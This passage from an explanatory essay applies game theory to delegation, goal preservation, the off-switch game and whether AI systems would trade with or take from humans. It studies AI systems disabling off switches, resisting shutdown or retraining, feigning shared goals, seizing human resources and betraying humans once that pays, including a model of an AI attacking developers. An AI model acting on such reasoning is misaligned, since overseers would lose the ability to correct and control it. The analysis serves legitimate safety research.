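In the example so far, misalignment helps the owner by making the manager more aggressive, because the rival produces less when it expects the manager's firm to produce more. If managers choose prices instead of quantities, a firm can charge more when its rival does. Fershtman and Judd show that owners of firms with somewhat different products then want managers who keep prices *above* the profit-maximising level.

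Suppose each firm sells 33 units, minus 2 for every dollar its own price exceeds cost, plus 1 for every dollar its rival's price exceeds cost. With two profit-maximising managers, both firms charge $11 above cost, sell 22 units and earn $242. If the first manager instead acts as if the unit cost were $1.50 higher than it is, that firm charges $11.80 above cost, and the second firm raises its markup to $11.20. The first owner now earns about $243. The second owner, who kept a profit-maximising manager and gained customers from the more expensive rival, earns about $251.

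If both owners choose their managers' goals with each other in mind, they both choose this value of 1.5. Each firm then charges 12 above cost and earns 252. Here the owners' attempts to influence each other leave them both better off, at their customers' expense.

An owner who misjudges the type of competition will distort the manager's goal in the wrong direction. In the price example, a manager who acts as if the cost were 1.5 *lower* earns the owner about 239, whereas an ordinary profit-maximiser would earn 242. So the case for a misaligned agent depends on how well the principal predicts others' responses to it.

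The reversal also depends on which contracts owners can write. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let owners reward or penalise managers for the rival's profit as well as their own firm's. With straight-line demand and a constant unit cost, this gives owners enough control over their managers that the outcome is the same whether the managers choose prices or quantities. Fershtman and Judd had excluded such contracts, partly because a firm has worse information about its competitor's profits than about its own. They also thought paying a manager to raise a competitor's profits might be illegal, because it so obviously helps firms collude.

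Gentler agents can also be useful in politics. Gibbs and Judd (2025) (a different Judd) consider a principal who chooses a representative to bargain over policy with others, some of whom can block proposals. For a wide range of principals, the best representative is more moderate than the principal. People who can block proposals have less reason to accept an extreme offer from somebody else now if they expect a reasonable one from this representative later. Unlike the principal who hires the sadist, a principal in this model never wants a representative more extreme than itself.

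### New instructions that leave nobody worse off

The owners in the quantity example both know what will happen without an agreement, so they can see that both would gain from agreeing to leave their managers' goals alone. In other conflicts, the parties can't agree on what would happen by default, so they can't agree on what counts as an improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, both will refuse to toss a coin to decide who does, even if the toss seems fair. Each driver also has a reason to claim to expect the other to swerve, whether or not they do.

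Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a way around the problem. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. A change to the agents' instructions is a *safe* Pareto improvement if it makes no principal worse off, however the agents would have played under the original instructions. The principals don't need to predict what their agents will do, or even assign probabilities to it.

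In one example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country is armed, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5. Each country is better off armed whatever the other does, so by default both arm, and war follows if both also demand the desert.

The parliaments could instead instruct their commissions to send no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war.

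| Who demands the desert | Real payoffs if both are armed | Real payoffs if neither is armed | Payoffs the commissions must use if neither is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions' payoffs are the same in the unarmed game as in the armed one, so they should make the same demands as before. If the first country would have got the desert, it still does. The countries' payoffs change only when both demand the desert, in which case each gets 1 instead of −3. For instance, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in sixteen, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The new instructions are just as safe if the commissions follow another pattern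 that nobody foresaw.

The false goal is essential because telling the commissions to fear a harmless clash preserves whatever bargaining strength each side had. If the parliaments only banned armies and let the commissions use the real payoffs, each commission would always demand the desert, since this brings 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands it and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Both countries would then get 1 for certain, and a country that had expected to get the desert and a payoff of 2 would reject that deal.

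In this case, misaligning both agents helps both principals. Each owner in the quantity example distorted the manager's goal to change what the rival would do, whereas the two parliaments distort their commissions' goals to make the worst outcome harmless while keeping behaviour the same.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need several assumptions. Both sides must be able to see the instructions, and the instructions must bind the commissions. Each parliament's instruction must apply only if the other gives the matching one, because a country that disarmed alone could end up with −5. The commissions must never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and removing such options must not change how they play. Finally, they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions or the scale of the payoffs.

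The last assumption is reasonable for ideal players but doubtful for people. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which participants cooperated significantly more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game". They add that chatbots built on large language models often respond to wording similarly to people, though not to the same degree. A commission influenced by names in this way might make more demands when a clash no longer involves soldiers, even if its instructions assign the clash the same number. The other country could then be worse off than before.

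Sometimes both principals gain when only one changes its agent's goal. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose projects and share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal as much of the resource as it can, so the second guards it closely, which slows both of them down. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing and make the robot value each honest outcome as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, the two choose between projects as they would have before, and both owners are better off.

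Principals can also achieve a safe improvement without using false goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the principals submit programs that first compute what their default versions would do. If the result would be wasteful and all the programs contain the same procedure, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for everyone. The paper's term for this is renegotiation.

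Many games have no safe improvement of the original kind. In ordinary Chicken, neither driver has an option that is always worse than another, so there are no spare options from which to build a harmless copy of the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make safe improvements possible in more games by letting the players make payments. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9, and every other outcome gives the two of them a combined payoff of 6. The drivers agree to write their moves on notes instead of driving. If both notes say to drive straight, the drivers choose an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, then pay an outsider 24, which leaves each with the same −9 as a crash. Neither has a reason to write a different move from the one they would have made on the road.

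The drivers sell the right to this payment in advance. If each drives straight with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random, the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. At that price, their combined expected payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. The sale must not affect how they play, so they can't raise the price by announcing that they plan to drive recklessly.

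To see how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements substantially more common, and larger. It also tended to make the players' interests harder to reconcile, because a game can have several safe improvements, and payments give the players more ways to divide the gains. The players must then bargain over which improvement to adopt, and they may fail to agree even though each one would make the worst outcome of the original conflict harmless.

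### People who delegate to artificial agents

These models assume principals who calculate well. Han and colleagues review experiments in which ordinary people delegate to artificial agents. In several of them, delegation made people treat one another better. Participants in bargaining games acted more fairly when they programmed an agent to bargain for them than when they bargained themselves.

Other experiments used a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Everyone wants the group to reach the target but would rather others contributed. Groups succeeded significantly more often when participants chose a ready-made agent or programmed one themselves.

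Han and colleagues interpret delegation here as a commitment. Someone who has handed the decisions to an agent can't abandon the plan halfway through, for example out of anger at a player who contributes too little. The commitment protects the plan from the participants' own later reactions, whereas the owner in the quantity example uses an aggressive manager to make the rival back down.

Being unable to change course can't be the whole explanation, though. In one experiment, participants could revise their agents' programs, and they still aimed for the target. A bad first round also seemed to influence them less than it did people who played without agents. Perhaps having to write down a plan for the whole game is enough to make people think beyond the next round.

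Although delegation made groups more likely to succeed, most participants said afterwards that they would prefer to play for themselves. Some had finished with much more than others, and Han and colleagues suggest that these unequal gains may explain the preference.

People also behave differently when they know the other player is a machine. A review of more than 160 experiments with computer players found that participants became more selfish and could learn to exploit opponents they knew were computers. Other experiments found that people cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, even when they expected the agents to be just as cooperative. A principal whose agent is visibly as willing to cooperate as the principal is may therefore get less cooperation in return than it would in person.

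Delegation also makes dishonesty easier. In a series of experiments that Han and colleagues describe, people were more likely to act dishonestly through an agent, and they preferred agents whose design spared them from asking openly for the cheating. Schelling's extortionist hires someone else because the victim wouldn't believe the threat otherwise, whereas these participants seem to have simply wanted the proceeds of cheating without having to order it.

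## Would an agent still protect its goals and its existence when others can respond?

An owner can earn more by giving a manager a goal other than profit, because rivals respond to the manager's goal. Similarly, an agent that can change its own goals may serve its original goal better by adopting a different one, if others would treat it better for having the new goal.

According to the single-agent argument, an agent has reason to keep its goals because a future self with different goals won't work for the present ones. This argument doesn't account for how other agents might respond, and it applies only to terminal goals. Agents often drop instrumental goals. For example, a traveller stops wanting to reach the station after hearing of a rail strike.

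### When a new goal serves the old one

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its terminal goals. Some could arise even for a lone agent. For example, it might want to become compassionate, or it might find that part of its goals takes up more storage than that part is ever likely to be worth.

Two of his exceptions require other agents. In the first, which he calls social signalling, others can see an agent's goals and use them to predict its behaviour. An agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain misses good deals, so it might adopt keeping its commitments as a terminal goal and let others verify the change. In the second, social preferences, others care about what the agent wants, as an employer may prefer staff who believe in the firm's cause. The agent might then change its goals to satisfy or frustrate that preference.

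Suppose an investor can entrust her savings to a broker who cares only about money. If she keeps her savings, each of them gets 1. If the broker takes the savings and manages them honestly, each gets 2. If he embezzles them, he gets 3 and she gets nothing. If she knows he cares only about money, she keeps her savings and he gets 1. If he came to value honesty for its own sake and could prove it, she would hire him and he would get 2, so he would make more money by changing his goals.

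The investor may not see the broker's goals so clearly. Suppose she runs a background check that exposes a dishonest broker with probability d, and hires anyone who passes. This makes sense for her if more than half of them are honest. A dishonest broker then expects 1 × d + 3 × (1 − d) = 3 − 2d, while an honest one gets 2, so a broker gains by becoming honest only if the check catches more than half of the dishonest brokers. The new goal must also be hard to reverse, because a broker who could go back to caring only about money would do so on his first day and take 3.

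Bostrom also describes a case where acting as if one had a goal works just as well as adopting it. Some agents treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere. Such an agent might become altruistic towards the others, since this would be evidence that they had become altruistic too. But it could get the same evidence by choosing altruistically each time, without changing its goals. Acting as if he had a different goal won't work for the broker if the investor can read his goals, because she knows that a broker who only wants money will prefer to embezzle her savings once he has them, whatever he planned beforehand.

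Honesty is also a much narrower goal than the investor's own. If the broker came to want only what she wants, he might give her his share of the profits, leaving him with 0 by his old standard, which is less than he had without the job. So an agent gains by adopting a principal's whole goal only if it gets something for its old goal that its new self can't or won't give back. For instance, a paperclip-maker might agree to the change in return for a stock of paperclips made in advance.

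### Which goals survive when others can see them

Economists have studied a similar question about evolution. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed treating people's preferences as a product of evolution, which is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. People in these models act on whatever goals they have, but how well a goal spreads depends on the material payoff its holders earn. Typically, everyone starts with the same goal, a few mutants with another goal appear, and all of them settle into an equilibrium. The mutants' goal spreads if they earn more than the others. Nobody chooses a goal deliberately, but as with the broker's honesty, a goal other than material gain has to bring in more money than wanting money does.

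*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), a survey, reports that if each person's payoff depends only on their own behaviour, pure self-interest is evolutionarily stable and any goal that leads to different behaviour is unstable. This is close to the single-agent argument for keeping one's goals. But if people interact and know one another's goals, pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of distortion benefits the player through its effect on opponents.

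In Güth and Yaari's example, reciprocity is the goal that survives. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) describes people who retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the harm. A shopkeeper who spends $50 to pursue a thief over $10 loses money each time, but if thieves know the shopkeeper will do this, they steal elsewhere.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates the direct and indirect effects of an unselfish goal. The goal directly lowers its holder's payoff, because the holder passes up chances to gain. It also changes how the other player behaves, which may benefit the holder by more than the direct loss. For the broker, honesty lowers the payoff by 1, the difference between embezzling and managing the savings honestly, but being hired at all is worth 2 to a broker who would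 embezzle.

If nobody can see the goal, only the direct loss remains. Alger and Weibull report that evolution favours pure self-interest in a large population where people meet at random and their goals are private. In 2007, the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared observable and hidden preferences. When players observe each other's preferences with high enough probability, only efficient outcomes, those with the largest total payoff, are stable. When players can't observe preferences, stable populations behave as though everyone cared only about material payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, players who can't observe preferences therefore end up with 1 each instead of 2.

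Unselfish goals can survive even when others can't see them, if people who have them meet each other more often than by chance. According to Alger and Weibull, evolution then favours people who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Visible unselfish goals don't always succeed. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models people who choose whom they play with, and finds that neither selfish preferences nor preferences for efficient outcomes always prevail.

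All of this creates an opening for mimics, who signal that they want to cooperate and then take advantage of anyone who believes them. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model goals and the ability to deceive as evolving together. More sophisticated players can sometimes mislead less sophisticated ones about what they want and intend to do, but sophistication is costly. Under fairly mild conditions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if a player's gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. That cost is the lowest available ratio of the cost of extra sophistication to the probability of fooling the least sophisticated players.

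In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, which is 1 more than from mutual cooperation, and the cooperator gets 0. If the sophistication needed to fool others lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 and works half the time, the player loses an average of 0.8 per successful deception. This is less than the gain of 1, so cooperation is unstable. If it works only a third of the time, the average loss is 1.2 and cooperation can last. Mutual defection is not stable in either case, because mutants could recognise one another and cooperate among themselves while defecting against everyone else.

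An agent therefore gains by adopting a principal's goal if the principal can verify the change, the agent can't easily undo it, and the principal's response helps the agent's old goal more than the change hurts it. If the principal can't observe goals, appearing to share the principal's goal may be enough.

### The off-switch game

Bostrom's argument that an agent would try to survive also depends on what its future self can do. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the robot still has this reason if it wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is.

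The robot moves first and has an action in mind. It can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. Both get the same payoff, which is 0 if the robot is off.

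Suppose the action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.75 and −3 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, its expected value is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. If it leaves the switch alone and waits for a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. This avoids a loss of 3 in a quarter of cases and raises the expected value to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

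If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

1.5 × (1 − e) − 0.75 × e = 1.5 − 2.25e

This falls to 0.75 when e = 1/3. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting at once, even though its only goal is to do what is best for her.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

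| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

A robot that learns what people want may therefore become less willing to wait for them. Once it is certain what they want, any human mistake is enough to make it act alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models the human's behaviour as a signal of her preferences, also links certainty about those preferences to a weaker incentive to defer to her.

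Human mistakes aren't usually spread so evenly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's decision to the value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The sensitivity is how much the probability of the human's approval rises for each extra unit of value. The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to approve actions of higher value. The second is what it would lose if it were switched off at random, as by a lightning strike. Waiting is better for the robot when the first term is larger.

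We shouldn't always want the robot to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases in its definition, which requires an agent to respond properly to shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. It also drops an earlier requirement that the agent never cause such a request, since an agent whose next action would be catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

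### Why this robot gives up its switch

The human's decision matters to the robot because it carries information about the action's value. If she allowed the action half the time regardless of its value, waiting would be worth 0.375, and the robot would act at once. The single-agent argument would then hold again, because a human who decides at random is just part of the environment.

An agent in a Markov decision process can treat an uncertain reward as the average reward, provided that it can't learn more about the reward from later observations. An off switch breaks this condition if its use gives the agent information about the reward. In this game, a reliable sensor that cut the power whenever the robot's action would do harm would work as well as the human. The human is useful here as a source of information about the robot's own goal, whereas the investor mattered to the broker because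 she reacted to his goal.

The robot also keeps its terminal goal. It accepts shutdown because being off serves that goal better than taking a bad action. By the usual argument for goal preservation, it would still have a reason to resist someone who tried to make it serve a different person.

The conclusion changes if the robot also wants something for itself. Suppose it still values what the human gets, but also gains B whenever it acts. When the action is bad, acting gives the robot B − 3 and being switched off gives it 0, so it disables the switch if B is more than 3, even though the human never makes mistakes. A robot that doesn't care about the human at all disables the switch for any B above 0.

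Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, since it would then be no use to anyone. This trade-off between uncertainty and usefulness gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too certain about the human has less incentive to let her switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the switch is the robot's only source of information. If it had others, it might disable the switch, find out what the human wants another way, and decide for itself.

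*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and discusses the off-switch game as an exception. The exception holds only if the agent has well-founded uncertainty about its objective and correctly models humans as the source of that objective. The paper also cites a result by Smitha Milli and others that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions. Deferring to people is therefore a different aim from doing the most good for them, even for an agent that wants nothing for itself.

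### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

People want an off switch mainly in case the machine malfunctions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a faulty robot may have no reason to obey the switch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is.

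Carey's robot can choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to half of the people the robot might work for and −50 to the rest, and the robot doesn't know which kind it works for. Its reward function is correct in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50.

The faulty robot is still uncertain, but both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are higher than 1, so nothing the human can tell it would make the safe action look better. It takes the risky action every time, which causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases bring at most 2 each, so the human can expect at most −0.6, whatever she does.

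An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, since a robot that expects 54 from continuing has no reason to shut down and get 0. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can first ask for the safe action and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This gives her 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

Hard-coding works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the human can give the command. If it can, Carey's faulty robot does. A large reward for shutting down removes this incentive, but then a robot without the fault also shuts down and does nothing useful. One could instead offer exactly the reward the robot expects from continuing, making it indifferent between the two. But then a small difference in reward can decide whether it keeps the switch. It keeps the switch if bypassing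 it would slightly reduce its reward, and bypasses it if it could gain slightly more by, say, using the switch's parts.

Carey made up the size of the loss and the chance of a sign error, so the example doesn't show how often such failures would happen. But it does show that uncertainty makes a robot accept correction only if the truth is among the possibilities the robot takes seriously, a condition the simpler model leaves out. Carey argues that meeting this condition for every mistake that could matter would take extreme precision and foresight. He prefers systems whose obedience depends on one small component that people can check, rather than on everything the system believes about human values.

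*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown instructions as part of a wider game in which an AI assists a human. An agent has incomplete preferences if it can't rank some options against each other. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank any amount of another. If the robot in the worked example ranked leaving the decision to the human above every other gain, it would keep waiting for her decision even when she made mistakes more than a third of the time. A less obedient robot could then sometimes give her more. This ranking wouldn't solve Carey's problem on its own, because a programming error could affect it too.

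### When the human and the AI know different things

Even an AI with the right goal and correct beliefs can have a reason to avoid shutdown. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) keep the shared payoff and the perfectly rational human, but give each side information the other lacks.

In one of their examples, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI doesn't know which. The AI has code that was written either for the old version or for the new one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

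| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. Their expected payoff is 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The human still stops the AI on 1.0 and lets it continue on 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4. This is their best plan, and it requires the AI to bypass the human half the time. She gains as much as the AI does. But someone watching an AI bypass its off switch can't easily tell whether it is following such a plan or pursuing a goal of its own.

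If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could always decide correctly, and the expected payoff would be 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the AI loses nothing by always waiting if the human knows everything the AI knows or if the AI can tell her all of it. Likewise, an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask her.

Between these extremes, better information for the human can make the AI wait less. A second version of the example has three operating systems (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two new kinds of code. If the human can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI to always wait, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can also tell 1.0 from 1.1, the best plan is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking and wait with the other, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. When the AI waits, she then knows which kind of code it has, and she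 can use the full version number to judge that code correctly.

Garber and colleagues show that telling the AI less, or letting it send the human a short message, can also make the AI wait less often. Giving the human more information can make the AI wait less even when she ignores what its request reveals, so the effect isn't only due to the AI using its silence or its requests as a signal.

These examples show what can happen, but not how common it is. Garber and colleagues assume that the AI makes a single decision and that human feedback takes no time or effort. If feedback does take time or effort, even a fully aligned AI has another reason to act without it. In the first worked example, waiting for a faultless human is worth 0.75 more than acting at once, so waiting is the worse choice if the delay and the use of the human's time lose more value than that. If the robot is 99% sure that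 the action is good, waiting gains only 0.03, and almost any such loss outweighs it.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI and a human who each have private information, with one penalty when the AI asks and another when the human oversees. The penalty for asking applies even if the human then trusts the AI without checking. In a version with a simple off switch and two situations that the AI can tell apart, the best plan never has the AI ask in both, because asking in the less worrying one adds a penalty and can't improve the human's decisions.

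*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of situations in which the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The original game is a special case with one decision and a human who always oversees. In the extended game, the AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about the human's goal. With suitable rewards, it learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when acting is safe. Designers could use such rewards to encourage deference in an AI whose goals are settled, but only if the rewards become part of what the AI wants. Turner warned that training doesn't guarantee this.

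## When does an agent that wants resources gain more by trading than by taking?

A robot that wants only what its owner wants has no reason to take her things for itself, but one with a different goal might want her land, energy or computers. It could buy or seize them. The single-agent argument is only that resources are useful for most goals, so the agent should choose whichever method brings in more.

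### The case for taking

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. The agent can act in every region, and its actions use up or produce resources that it can spend in other regions. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total value. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally, and humans might live in such a region.

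Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan extracts resources from the humans' region if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to act there in a way that returns all the resources it uses plus some extra, as solar panels produce more energy than was used to make them. The extra must also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without any resources from that region. Caring a little about the region isn't enough to prevent this. If the agent values the region's best state 5 units more than its worst, and the region's resources are worth 6 units elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

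They illustrate this with regions made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit in any region destroys it and yields one unit of energy, which the agent can spend to flip a 0 to a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one, because it could always do better by burning any two that remained. It also changes the regions it does care about, flipping or burning their 0s regardless of the pattern the inhabitants wanted.

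Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the argument that powerful AI systems would leave us alone because space contains far more energy than Earth. They reply that an agent can take the resources of both. It would spare Earth only if extracting the planet's resources used more than it yielded. They find this implausible because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

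The theorem assumes, though, that taking resources yields at least as much as it uses. If people defended their bits so well that burning one used two units of energy and yielded only one, the agent would leave them alone. Humans appear in the model only as part of a region whose reactions the agent can predict. They can't attack first, because nothing that happens in a region can reduce the resources the agent keeps outside it. Trade is another way of extracting resources, and the agent uses it as long as it yields more than force.

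### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

Fighting uses up things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from this observation and asks why states ever go to war instead of agreeing to its likely outcome beforehand.

Suppose a human and an AI both want a prize worth 100. If they go to war, the AI wins the prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the human. Any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. The range is 20 wide because war would waste 20 in total.

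A stronger AI gets more without having to fight. If its chance of winning were 0.95, it would accept no less than 85, and the human would rather give up the whole prize than fight. So power is still worth having in this model, consistent with Bostrom's argument, but the AI does better by using it to bargain than to fight. The human also avoids a fight, but may keep little or none of the prize.

War can still happen if the two sides disagree about how likely each is to win. Suppose the AI puts its chances at 0.75 and the human puts them at 0.5. The AI won't accept less than 65, and the human won't offer more than 60. With these costs, a deal is impossible whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the human's estimate of them by more than 0.2.

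### When one side is getting stronger

A second cause of war doesn't require any disagreement. Suppose a prize of 100 becomes available in each of four periods, and a war settles who gets all the prizes still to come. The AI would win a war now with probability 0.6. If there is peace in the first period, its chance of winning rises to 0.95 for the remaining periods. Both sides know all this.

Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 to the human. If the human waits, the AI can offer at most the entire first prize, worth 100. From the second period on, the AI could fight for the other three prizes and expect 0.95 × 300 − 10 = 275, so it would leave the human at most 25 of the remaining 300. Waiting is therefore worth at most 125 to the human, so the human fights now.

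War now is worth 230 to the AI, so both sides would prefer any deal that gives the human between 150 and 170 of the 400. But the human could get that much only if the AI handed over at least 50 after becoming strong. The AI would like to commit to this now but can't, and once it is strong it would do better to fight than to keep its promise.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.72 in the second period, 0.84 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth, then in the second period the AI would expect 206 from fighting and could leave the human 94. Adding the first prize gives the human 194, well above the 150 the human would expect from fighting at once. The two can then keep the peace in the later periods too, although the AI ends up just as strong.

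An agent can also gain by visibly giving up some of its future strength. If the AI could cap its later chance of winning at 0.8, it would leave the human up to 70 from the last three prizes, and peace would again be possible. The AI could then get as much as 250, compared with 230 from the war it would face without the cap. The single-agent argument implies an agent should never want such a cap.

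### When betrayal ends the relationship

Two parties that trade repeatedly don't always need binding promises. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 points per round if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose they expect to trade indefinitely, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. With a discount factor δ, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

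3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

which means δ ≥ 0.5. A party that values the next round at half of this one, or more, has reason to keep its word. The two must not know in advance which round is the last, since both would cheat in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

The calculation holds only if the victim survives to punish the betrayer. If one betrayal destroys the victim and gives the betrayer w in every later round, cooperating is at least as good as betraying only if δ ≥ 2/(5 − w).

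| Winner's reward in each later round | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | Cooperation never holds |

At w = 3, the winner gets as much alone as it did from trading, plus an extra 2 in the round of the betrayal. Patience doesn't deter betrayal here, because the winner loses nothing in later rounds. With w above 3, a patient agent gains even more from betrayal. A human and an AI can therefore rely on repeated trade only if each would be worse off in later rounds without the other.

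### Legal rights as a basis for trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for getting humans and AI systems to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems about as capable as people should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can.

They start from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma:

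| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose the right guarantees the AI 1,500 instead of 0 when humans exploit it, taken from the humans' payoff. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, which would get it only 1,000, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever the AI gains from it comes out of their share.

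A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose contracts for ordinary exchanges, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. Courts can enforce these one at a time. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking at the start.

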